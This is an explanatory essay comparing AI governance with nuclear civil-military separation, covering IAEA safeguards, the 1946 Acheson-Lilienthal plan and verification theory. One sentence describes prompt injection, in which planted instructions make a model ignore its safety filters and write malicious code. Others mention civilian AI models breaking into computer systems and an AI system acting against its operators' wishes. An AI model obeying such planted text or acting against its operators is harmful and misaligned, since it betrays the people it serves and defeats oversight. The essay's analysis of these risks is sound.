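# Civil-military separation and the safety of civilian AI systems

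## What civil-military separation means and why AI puts it in question

Civil-military separation means separating a technology's civilian uses from its military ones and applying different rules to each. Nuclear energy is the usual example. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised to keep its nuclear material in peaceful use, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI that draws on nuclear precedents. Many other AI proposals also draw on them. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and judged nuclear models dominant among proposals about catastrophic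 risk and international security.

Even if such a system worked perfectly for AI, and every civilian AI system stayed civilian, that probably wouldn't be enough to make those systems safe. A nuclear power station can melt down even if none of its fuel is ever used in a bomb, and the same is probably true of AI: a system can be dangerous without being put to military use. Separation might still be useful in other ways, or it might make civilian systems more dangerous than they need to be. Much depends on how people define "separation" and "safe".

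### Two arrangements under one name

Nuclear inspectors look for diversion, which is the movement of material, equipment or capability from a declared civilian use to a prohibited one. A government declares what it has, and an outsider checks whether any of it has gone missing.

Lawmakers and diplomats also separate civilian from military uses through scope exclusions, which limit what a rule or mandate covers. The European Union's AI Act leaves out systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and the United Nations has confined its new scientific panel on AI to the non-military domain, as Viveros Álvarez (2026) points out in *Piercing the Veil*. Conversely, diplomats who negotiate over autonomous weapons mostly do not address civilian AI.

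The practical difference is that under a scope exclusion, no inspector is responsible for noticing when a company sells a civilian system to an army, even though the sale moves the system to a different set of rules, or to none. Subjects that involve both civilian and military AI can also go unaddressed. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) give an example in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*. Negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, largely left out how others might turn civilian AI into a weapon, because military AI was beyond their remit. Meanwhile, the main forums on military AI considered only systems under development for armed forces. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) describes such boundaries as porous at best when a technology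 is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications.

No international body checks whether civilian AI is being diverted to military use. The nearest equivalent is a proposal in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) for devices on AI chips. These could, for instance, block ordinary civilian chips from training models on risky biological data, restricting such training to controlled facilities. More speculatively, a chip might detect that it was steering a military drone and lock itself. The paper acknowledges that states may not need these devices if their intelligence services can already find the important military facilities.

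### Rules about purpose and rules about hazard

Diversion checks and scope exclusions are purpose-based, meaning they apply according to what someone uses a technology for. A hazard-based rule applies according to how dangerous an activity is, regardless of who carries it out or why. The draft superintelligence treaty contains one such rule, a ban on large, unmonitored clusters of AI chips. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through another in a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Both countries would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), whether an advertising company or an air force conducts it.

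Hazard-based rules avoid arguments about intent, but they need a measurable proxy for danger, which can become outdated. Daley concedes that better algorithms could let a developer stay under the threshold and still produce the capability that the threshold was meant to catch. Real regimes also mix hazard-based and purpose-based rules. Nuclear safeguards are based on purpose, yet concern about diversion is greatest at enrichment and reprocessing plants, because weapon-usable material is easiest to obtain there.

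### Safety, security and safeguards

Nuclear specialists keep apart three kinds of protection that discussions of AI often run together.

*Safety* means preventing unintended harm. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) lists events that safety engineers plan for, including earthquakes, broken pipes, loss of electric power, and a worker following the wrong procedure. For AI, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that has gaps in its training data and gives false medical advice to someone who then relies on it. More alarming examples came in 2026, when several civilian AI models broke into real computer systems.

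*Security* means protecting a technology against theft, sabotage and deliberate misuse by unauthorized people. At a nuclear power station, the main fear is sabotage that releases radioactive material. A comparable threat to AI is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads to make it ignore its safety filters and write malicious code.

*Safeguards* are the accounting and inspections used to check whether nuclear material declared as peaceful stays out of weapons. For example, an inspector might seal a container of plutonium and return later to see whether the seal is intact. The AI example has to be a hypothetical one, such as a chip that would block training on dangerous biological data outside a controlled facility.

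Nuclear safeguards are designed to check on governments. Seals and cameras may help reveal a theft, but according to the IAEA paper they do not necessarily prevent one. They have even less to do with accidents. National regulators keep control of reactor safety, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes, while an outside party, the IAEA, is responsible for safeguards. The sites of greatest concern also differ, since most power reactors offer poor opportunities for diverting nuclear material, but an accident at one could contaminate a region. A clean safeguards inspection therefore does not show that a reactor is safe from accidents.

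The three can help or hinder one another. A reactor's containment building both contains radiation and keeps attackers out, but a barrier that slows intruders may also slow workers escaping a fire. Specialists therefore coordinate the three but do not treat success at one as evidence of success at another.

Writers on AI use the word "safety" more loosely. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report*, a large government-backed review of the evidence, counts malicious use as a safety matter. That is reasonable for a general survey, but it hides the distinction that matters most for judging civil-military separation. Separation might plausibly stop some deliberate misuse by states, but it is much harder to see how it would stop an accident.

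### How one model comes to serve many uses

These debates centre on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A company trains such a model at great expense on an enormous amount of text and other data. The result is a file of numbers, called the model's weights, that isn't tied to any one line of work. Customers adapt the model by adding instructions, documents and access to software tools, and may also train it further. The same model can then answer patients' questions for a clinic, write code for a bank and sort reports for an intelligence service.

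*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI "unusually small". Viveros Álvarez cites reports that the United States used Claude, a model that Anthropic also sells to the public, in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. A government may need only a new contract and a new set of instructions to move a model from office work to military planning, whereas it needs time and an enrichment or reprocessing plant to make a bomb from ordinary uranium reactor fuel.

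### Why some technologies are harder to police than others

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, gives the most developed theory of whether a civil-military line can be enforced for a technology like AI. Almost every technology is dual-use, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have managed to limit some weapons but not others. The paper argues that the outcome depends on information. Each party to an agreement must see enough to catch the others cheating, but whatever it lets them see may expose its own weaknesses. Two properties of a technology affect how severe this trade-off is.

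The first is distinguishability, how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical appearance, how similarly the military and civilian versions are developed, where and how people deploy the finished product, and how fast an owner could convert it. A battleship of the 1920s, for example, had heavy guns and armour that no merchant ship carried. When the two uses look alike, a state can cheat without hiding anything, and its rivals need either much better intelligence or on-site inspectors to detect it.

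The other property, integration, is how deeply a technology is embedded in both the civilian economy and the armed forces. Signs of high integration are a wide range of uses and a low cost for each additional use. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors learn by accident about things unrelated to the agreement. To verify a ban on armed drones, for example, foreign inspectors might have to visit factories that make commercial drones. There they could learn about weak points that other military drones share, the country's capacity to produce drones in wartime, and trade secrets about power systems.

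Combining the two properties gives four situations:

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Best prospects. The superpowers limited long-range missiles in the 1970s. | States need intrusive inspection but can tolerate it. Nuclear material is the leading case. |
| **High integration** | States resist inspection but can manage without much of it. Naval powers checked the treaties of 1922 and 1930 through their own intelligence. | Worst prospects, the "dead zone". Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. |

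The bottom right-hand corner is the hardest case. Low distinguishability means an agreement needs more inspection, and high integration means each inspection exposes more. Inspectors would therefore need more access to detect cheating than governments will accept.

To test this, Vaynman and Volpe examined all 24 technologies that, by their definition, modern states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. They split some in two where the properties had changed over time, which made 29 episodes. By their own grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. The moderate case is biotechnology since 1953, where states agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification.

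That score looks somewhat inflated, because the same two people defined the categories, placed the cases in them and graded the fit. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone, and one of these is motor vehicles, for which they record no agreement. They note that states considered agreements on cyber weapons, drones and satellites, but include no such note for motor vehicles. Perhaps nobody wanted to limit motor vehicles, in which case the example shows little about why agreements fail.

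The cases that changed category are better evidence, since the rivals stayed the same while the technology changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks collapsed. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites, while missiles were kept in hardened silos. American analysts could now tell them apart, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better spy satellites and rough parity between the two arsenals also helped, but in the intelligence estimates that Vaynman and Volpe quote, the main factor is that space rockets had become different from missiles.

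Civilian and military space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspectors, because American officials were confident they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon. Over the next decade spacecraft learned to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Meanwhile, satellites had come into wide use in both the military and commerce. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections intrusive enough to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information about American systems.

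Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, and this comparison matters most for AI. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States still accepted inspectors, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to low integration, meaning that nuclear facilities are separate from nearly everything else, so a visitor learns little about the rest of a country's economy or army. When West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, they meant nuclear secrets.

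AI is not among the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe excluded anything that improves other weapons without being a weapon itself, so their conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone, with any sign of a system's military purpose hidden in its code and uses so widespread that inspecting one system might expose many others. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, and accept that states would then respond only after the damage is done.

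They may be too pessimistic. Daley places frontier computing somewhere between missiles and biotechnology, because a large training cluster is easy to spot and uses a lot of power, even if research, commerce and intelligence work all run on it. Integration is also partly a choice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping AI data centres off military sites so that inspectors could visit them without seeing anything else. Decisions about design and siting made civilian and military rockets easier to tell apart, and could do the same for some AI infrastructure. This is less likely to work for model weights, which fit on a few disks.

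### The argument against separation

Vaynman and Volpe ask whether states can verify a limit on weapons, but not whether anything on the civilian side is safe. A complete case against separation must address both questions, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. Civil-military separation governs AI according to whether its use is civilian or military.
2. Civilian AI systems can cause serious harm without any military involvement.
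3. A civilian purpose does not prevent such harm, which depends on what a system can do and on how people build, test and run it.
4. So even a perfectly enforced line would leave serious risks from civilian AI in place.
5. The line is also unusually hard to enforce, because the same models and chips serve both sides.
6. Therefore the risks of civilian AI undermine civil-military separation.

Boulanin and colleagues provide much of the support for the second premise. They sort the dangers of civilian AI into misuse, accidents and slower structural effects on society, all of which can arise without military involvement. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake audio clip appeared in which a candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The candidate lost, though whether the clip decided the result is disputed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*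 (2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 roundtable also found the risks of AI more widely spread across military and civilian settings than those of nuclear weapons. They considered AI's risks more uncertain too, so the premise is easier to defend as a claim about which harms can happen than about how often they will.

Some military purposes do make a model more dangerous, as when it chooses bombing targets rather than writes advertisements. The third premise still holds, because the argument requires only that a civilian purpose does not guarantee safety.

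Viveros Álvarez makes the strongest claim about the fifth premise, that governments and companies have blurred the line so far that separation "no longer exists in practice". This is an overstatement, because laws, contracts and procurement budgets still depend on the line, even though people often cross it.

The real trouble is the word "undermine" in the last step, which could mean any of three things.

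**Separation is not enough for safety.** This modest claim follows from the first four premises. The nuclear field accepted it long ago by building a safety system alongside safeguards. For AI, it is mainly an objection to proposing a nuclear-style inspection agency as an answer to accidents.

The claim that separation is useless holds only if separation also fails at its own job. Failing at other jobs is not enough. Safeguards exist to catch diversion, so the claim depends on the fifth premise and on whether diversion is the right concern when a government can simply buy the model.

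The claim that separation does harm requires showing that people would be safer without it. Tucker, in *Civil sector vulnerabilities and NATO's strategic role* (2025), finds the historical split understandable but warns of a "false dichotomy" that makes civilian AI appear to have little to do with international security. Viveros Álvarez adds that developers can escape oversight by choosing between forums. But *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* warns that as the separation erodes, governments may extend security controls to ordinary research, with blackouts on publication and limits on where scientists may travel.

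Nuclear and AI cases can test each of these claims. The reactor accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima bear on whether separation is sufficient, while the record of inspectors and India's division of its reactors bear on whether it is useful. The claim that separation is harmful rests mostly on evidence from AI, where laws leave out military systems and companies sell the same model to both civilian and military customers.

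## The 1946 plan to divide atomic work by danger instead of purpose

The most detailed American plan for controlling atomic energy after the Second World War did not rely on a line between civilian and military uses. In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee asked five consultants how the United Nations might control the technology. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and three company executives. The group answered that March with *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee.

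### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants unanimously rejected a plan to outlaw atomic bombs but let each country run its own nuclear plants under inspection, though they, like most people, had started with that idea. Their basic objection was that much of the work is the same whether a country wants electricity or bombs. Plutonium that a reactor makes for fuel would also work in a bomb, so the plan would depend heavily on each government's promise not to use it that way. Governments that doubted each other's promises would have a reason to cheat first.

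Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they inspected. A bomb can use plutonium or uranium-235, a rare isotope of uranium that enrichment plants concentrate. An inspector who has never heard of a new enrichment method can't look for the factory that uses it, and its owner has every reason to keep the method secret. Yet the consultants doubted that good scientists would want a job that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith. They thought it might attract the sort of person who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition.

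The consultants also cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of one type would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Somebody would have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to hate this as much as anyone. This is an early example of Vaynman and Volpe's trade-off between detection and exposure. But the consultants were too pessimistic about what governments would accept, since most countries later allowed inspectors into plants that they or their companies owned.

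### Which work counted as dangerous

Barnard and colleagues proposed that only an international agency be allowed to mine uranium. Anyone else's mine would then be a violation as soon as it opened, whatever its purpose. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors who found a mine would have to work out where the ore was going.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of three problems in making a bomb, either as it stood or after subtle alterations. The problems were getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and building a weapon from that material. A uranium mine therefore counted as dangerous, even though nobody can make a bomb from ore alone.

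| Activity | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Safe | Tracers are no help in making a bomb |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | There is too little fuel, and it is of the wrong quality |
| Running large power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe, with some supervision | Turning the fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |
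| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | This supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | This can produce uranium-235 for bombs |
| Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | Dangerous | The plutonium can go into bombs, even if the reactor also supplies power |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | This helps turn the material into a weapon |

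Under this hazard-based rule, a plutonium-producing reactor that also heated a city would come under international ownership even if nobody doubted the government's intentions. The consultants didn't think the line was sharp, and they expected it to move as the science changed, so they wanted the agency to keep re-examining it.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in the chapter reprinted by Atomic Archive, argues against putting all atomic work under the agency. It says a complete monopoly would be hard to live under, might lose public support, and could cut the agency's experts off from everyone else in the field. The report therefore sought to leave as much work as possible in national and private hands.

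### What the Atomic Development Authority would own

The agency, called the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world and run the mines and refineries. It would also own the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, eventually including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would do its own research on atomic explosives, because it would need to know at least as much as anyone trying to evade it.

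Countries could lease denatured fuel from the Authority and use it in reactors under licence. The consultants estimated that if nuclear power grew large, about half would come from the Authority's own plants and half from these licensed reactors. The Authority's engineers would visit the licensed reactors often, mainly to give technical advice, and would see what was going on there. If the Authority suspected a secret plant somewhere it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government for access.

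The plan would not physically stop a government from seizing the plants on its territory. The consultants thought a UN guard could be little more than a token, so they wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. A seizure would then give clear warning and leave the other countries with similar facilities. This would have put dangerous plants in more countries than in 1946, when the United States had nearly all of them.

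### How much depended on denaturing

Denaturing fissile material (the material that sustains a nuclear chain reaction) means mixing in another isotope of the same element so that the material is hard to use in bombs but still works as reactor fuel. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so a country that wanted to separate them again would need a plant like the ones at Oak Ridge, though smaller.

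The consultants' case for leaving large power reactors in national hands depended heavily on denaturing. They admitted that a country could remove the added isotope with enough effort, and that new bomb designs might one day make the denatured material usable without removing it. Some of the public were more optimistic about denaturing, and in April twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, tried to correct that impression. In a statement included in the State Department's press notice *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they wrote that denaturing alone could not make a system of control safe enough, and that in some cases it would only make the bomb weaker. They thought a country would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If the plants already existed, it might need only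 some months. It would therefore be unwise to count on even a year's delay without good reason to believe that no such plants existed. Getting that assurance means searching for hidden plants, the kind of inspection the consultants had hoped to keep small.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing, as described in the plan, is not technically possible. That seems too sweeping for uranium, because ordinary power-station fuel is mostly uranium-238 and can't be made into a bomb without further enrichment. But some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium inside a running reactor, and plutonium is much harder to denature reliably.

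If denaturing fails, tracers still count as safe, and so do the smallest research reactors, because they hold so little material. But the large power reactors have to be reclassified as dangerous. The Authority would then control most of the half of the industry that the consultants had meant to leave open, which would bring it close to the complete monopoly they had thought unworkable.

### "Safe" meant useless for bombs

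The consultants used "safe" to mean that an activity could not easily contribute to a bomb, which has little to do with preventing accidents. They classed large power reactors as safe partly because anyone diverting the fuel would first have to remove the highly radioactive fission products, which would be difficult and conspicuous. Those same products make a reactor accident dangerous. They wanted the choice of sites for the Authority's plants to take into account where people needed power, how easy a plant would be to control, and whether any country would gain a military advantage.

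A reactor could pass the plan's danger test and still melt down, regardless of who owned it. A hazard-based rule for AI would also leave out accident risks if regulators sorted models only by how much they could help someone build a weapon.

### Baruch's version and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Baruch kept the plan's outline but made it more hawkish. Members of the Security Council would lose their veto on atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up anything comparable.

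Baruch also wanted private industry to do the mining and refining. This got less attention than the veto, but it weakened the hazard-based rule at the first stage of production, because once private mines are legal, someone has to check where the ore goes.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with his own plan. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and punish violations under their own laws. One UN committee would organise exchanges of information, another would check compliance, and the veto would remain. The plan concentrated on disarmament and barely covered control of raw materials, so it came close to simply outlawing the bomb, an approach the American consultants had considered and rejected. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet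 Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Many American officials expected the United States to stay ahead for years and wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army. It was also hard to order the steps so that both sides stayed secure. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its atomic progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking to see both at the start.

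Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose study Hatz summarises, emphasise fairness. In their account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. They conclude that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

These explanations overlap. Zaidi and Dafoe also describe Soviet anger about the order of the steps, and *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the transition. The explanations differ on whether better terms would have helped. If unfairness was the main obstacle, an earlier American concession might have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt this and think success would have required a much bigger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military equality between the two countries.

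Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, which supports Zaidi and Dafoe's account. This is one diplomat's recollection, and they warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Still, the fairness explanation doesn't easily explain why Stalin wanted the bomb before anyone had offered him terms. Neither account shows that dividing atomic work by danger was unworkable, because the negotiations collapsed before anyone could try it.

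### Reconsidering a monopoly for AI

Many current designs for an AI agency start from the inspection system that countries adopted after the 1946 plan failed. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) returns to the 1946 idea and compares it with two alternatives.

One alternative is a non-proliferation regime, which would limit the spread of advanced AI and set norms for its use. They consider this the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent, but warn that it may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons. It also risks dividing the world into countries with the technology and countries without it, a familiar complaint about the nuclear regime.

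The other is a set of verified restrictions on developing and using AI. These would address more risks, but there may be no technical way to check compliance. They also face a political difficulty, as Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it.

The case for reconsidering an international monopoly is partly that the alternatives look weak and partly that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring. The reasoning of 1946 helps to explain why monitoring would be less invasive. If one organisation alone may train the most dangerous models, inspectors need only find unauthorised laboratories that train them, rather than judge what hundreds of lawful laboratories intend to do with theirs.

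The main objection is sovereignty, since governments would have to give an outside body control of a technology they consider vital to their defence and economies. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this loss of sovereignty, and conclude that it is too soon to say which of the three regimes is most feasible. Governments would probably be giving up more than in 1946. Uranium had few commercial uses then, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is already a major economic technology, developed mainly by private companies. A blog essay, Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), draws the opposite lesson from the same history, suggesting that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly.

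The 1946 plan also had a physical advantage, because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The consultants said that control would be vastly more difficult if bombs could be made from clay or iron. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but better algorithms can reduce how many a developer needs.

An international monopoly would do less to prevent accidents than to prevent weapons. The consultants thought a plutonium plant became less dangerous in international hands because they feared a national government would use it to make bombs. If an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, putting the United Nations in charge wouldn't by itself make it safe, although the operators might have more time to test it if no rival were about to overtake them.

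## How nuclear safeguards keep civilian material out of weapons

After the 1946 plan failed, countries built the kind of inspection system that the Americans who wrote it had rejected. Inspectors do fairly well with material that a government declares and lets them see, but much worse with material it hides.

### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency. The Soviet Union had its own bomb by then, so the United States could no longer offer to give up a monopoly. Eisenhower suggested instead that the nuclear powers deposit some of their uranium with the agency, which would make it available to other countries for electricity, medicine and farming. Those countries would get help with nuclear technology and promise in return not to use it for military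 purposes.

The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, took effect in July 1957 and appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). It directs the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not "further any military purpose". The Statute also keeps parts of Eisenhower's plan for a uranium bank. Countries may deposit material with the agency, which must spread its stores so that no country or region holds too much, much as the consultants of 1946 had wanted. In practice, countries mostly bought their fuel from one another, and inspection became far more important than lending.

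At first, inspectors checked only particular items. If a country bought a reactor on condition that the IAEA inspect it, inspectors checked that reactor and the plutonium it made. But the country could build a second reactor without outside help and keep inspectors away from it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, closed this gap for most of the world. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. In exchange, these countries keep their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

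The treaty also narrowed what inspectors check for. The Statute rules out "any military purpose", but the NPT rules out only nuclear explosives, so it allows military uses such as submarine reactors.

### What the inspectors are trying to detect

Diplomats wrote INFCIRC/153, a model text for the new inspection agreements, in the early 1970s (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies). Its stated objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons, to other nuclear explosives or to "purposes unknown". The last phrase means that inspectors don't have to find a bomb if material has left its declared use without explanation. The other half of the objective is to deter diversion, on the theory that a government may not try it if it expects inspectors to notice early.

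The agreement's objective does not include preventing accidents. The agreement covers safety mainly by limiting inspectors, who must not interfere with the safe running of a plant and must follow its health and safety rules. The agency's earlier inspection rules from the 1960s also barred inspectors from operating a plant or directing its staff. An inspector who noticed a failing cooling pump could not have used those rules to order a shutdown.

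A separate clause of the Statute lets the agency write safety standards. These apply to the agency's own operations and to projects it assists, but otherwise only where governments ask for them. The main treaties on reactor safety came after Chernobyl.

The IAEA sets numbers for both "significant" and "timely". Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) treats a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, after allowing for losses during manufacture.

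| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within one month |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Within three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

The deadlines are based on how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Converting separated plutonium might take only weeks, whereas a country with spent fuel must first extract the plutonium. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, planners make the pessimistic assumption that the country has already built the plants it needs, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb.

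The International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, 8 kg, is better understood as a planning figure than as a safe limit, because the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg and a skilled designer can build a weapon with less.

### From declaration to the Security Council

Soon after its safeguards agreement takes effect, a country sends the agency a list of all the nuclear material the agreement covers and information about the design of each plant. Mines and ore-processing works are exempt, and full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Under the 1946 plan, by contrast, control began at the mines.

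The country then accounts for its nuclear material. It divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", zones where staff measure all the material that enters and leaves, and reports changes in stock within 30 days of the end of each month. Staff also periodically measure all the material present and compare the result with the records.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. While a seal stays intact, they have less need to measure a container's contents again. Specialists call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". It is easier to maintain than to restore, because a camera that was off for a month leaves no footage of that month to review.

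Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material. They can read the plant's records, make their own measurements, take duplicate samples and check that the plant's instruments are accurate. On routine visits, though, they may go only to agreed "strategic points", and the agreement limits the number of visits to the minimum needed. A government can also object to a particular inspector. These limits protect commercial secrets, and governments would not admit inspectors without them, as Vaynman and Volpe's theory would predict.

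If a government's explanations are inadequate, the IAEA may ask for a special inspection, which can go beyond the places inspectors usually visit. This access requires the government's consent. If the government refuses, the matter goes to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors, which can demand urgent action.

The Board can act on a finding that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It does not have to prove that material is missing, let alone that anyone built a weapon. A government therefore gains little legally by keeping inspectors out and then pointing to the lack of evidence.

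The last step is a report to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can cut off its own assistance and suspend a country's membership privileges, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Each of the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states can veto those sanctions.

### How accounting can miss ten bombs' worth of plutonium

At an ordinary power reactor, accounting mostly means counting fuel assemblies, which are large and numbered. Accounting is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. The dissolved plutonium moves through pipes and tanks, and some of it sticks to the equipment. Staff have to estimate the amount from volumes, concentrations and samples, all of which have some error.

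The basic calculation is a balance over a period, usually a year:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". PB is the physical stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and has 540 kg left. It should have 550 kg according to its records, so 10 kg is unaccounted for, which is more than one significant quantity.

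If a plant can measure a year's plutonium flow of 8,000 kg to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A plant that had lost no plutonium could therefore report a 10 kg shortfall by chance, and a plant that had lost some to a weapons programme could still report a surplus.

The problem gets worse if inspectors want to be confident in an accusation. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and errors follow a bell curve, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 130 kg to limit false alarms to 5%. A government would then have to take about 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs by the agency's own measure, before inspectors had a 95% chance of raising the alarm. The standard agreement reflects this difficulty by requiring the agency to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount of material unaccounted for.

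Calculating the balance every month instead of once a year helps, because the monthly flow is only about 670 kg and a 1% error comes to less than 7 kg. But a government could take 2 kg every month, which would be too little to detect in any single balance and would add up to 24 kg by the end of the year. Adding the twelve balances together exposes this only if the monthly errors are independent and partly cancel out, which reduces the annual uncertainty to about 23 kg. If a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction each month, the errors accumulate and the annual uncertainty is back to 80 kg.

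Because the accounts alone might never reveal the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, inspectors also watch the routes out of the plant. During construction, they can check the pipes against the drawings for hidden outlets. They put cameras and seals where plutonium could leave, so that any legitimate movement has to pass a measuring point. Their own instruments can track tank levels continuously, and their own analyses of samples make it harder for the operator to falsify results. A government that wanted to divert 8 kg would then have to fool several independent systems at once.

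The standard agreement allows up to 30 × √E inspector-days a year at a plant handling plutonium, where E is the plant's annual flow or stock in kilograms, whichever is greater. For 8,000 kg, this comes to about 2,700 days, or seven inspectors on site every day. A power reactor gets at most about two months of one inspector's time a year. Seven inspectors a day is still far fewer than the 300 that the consultants of 1946 feared one type of enrichment plant would need.

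### How sharp the nuclear line is

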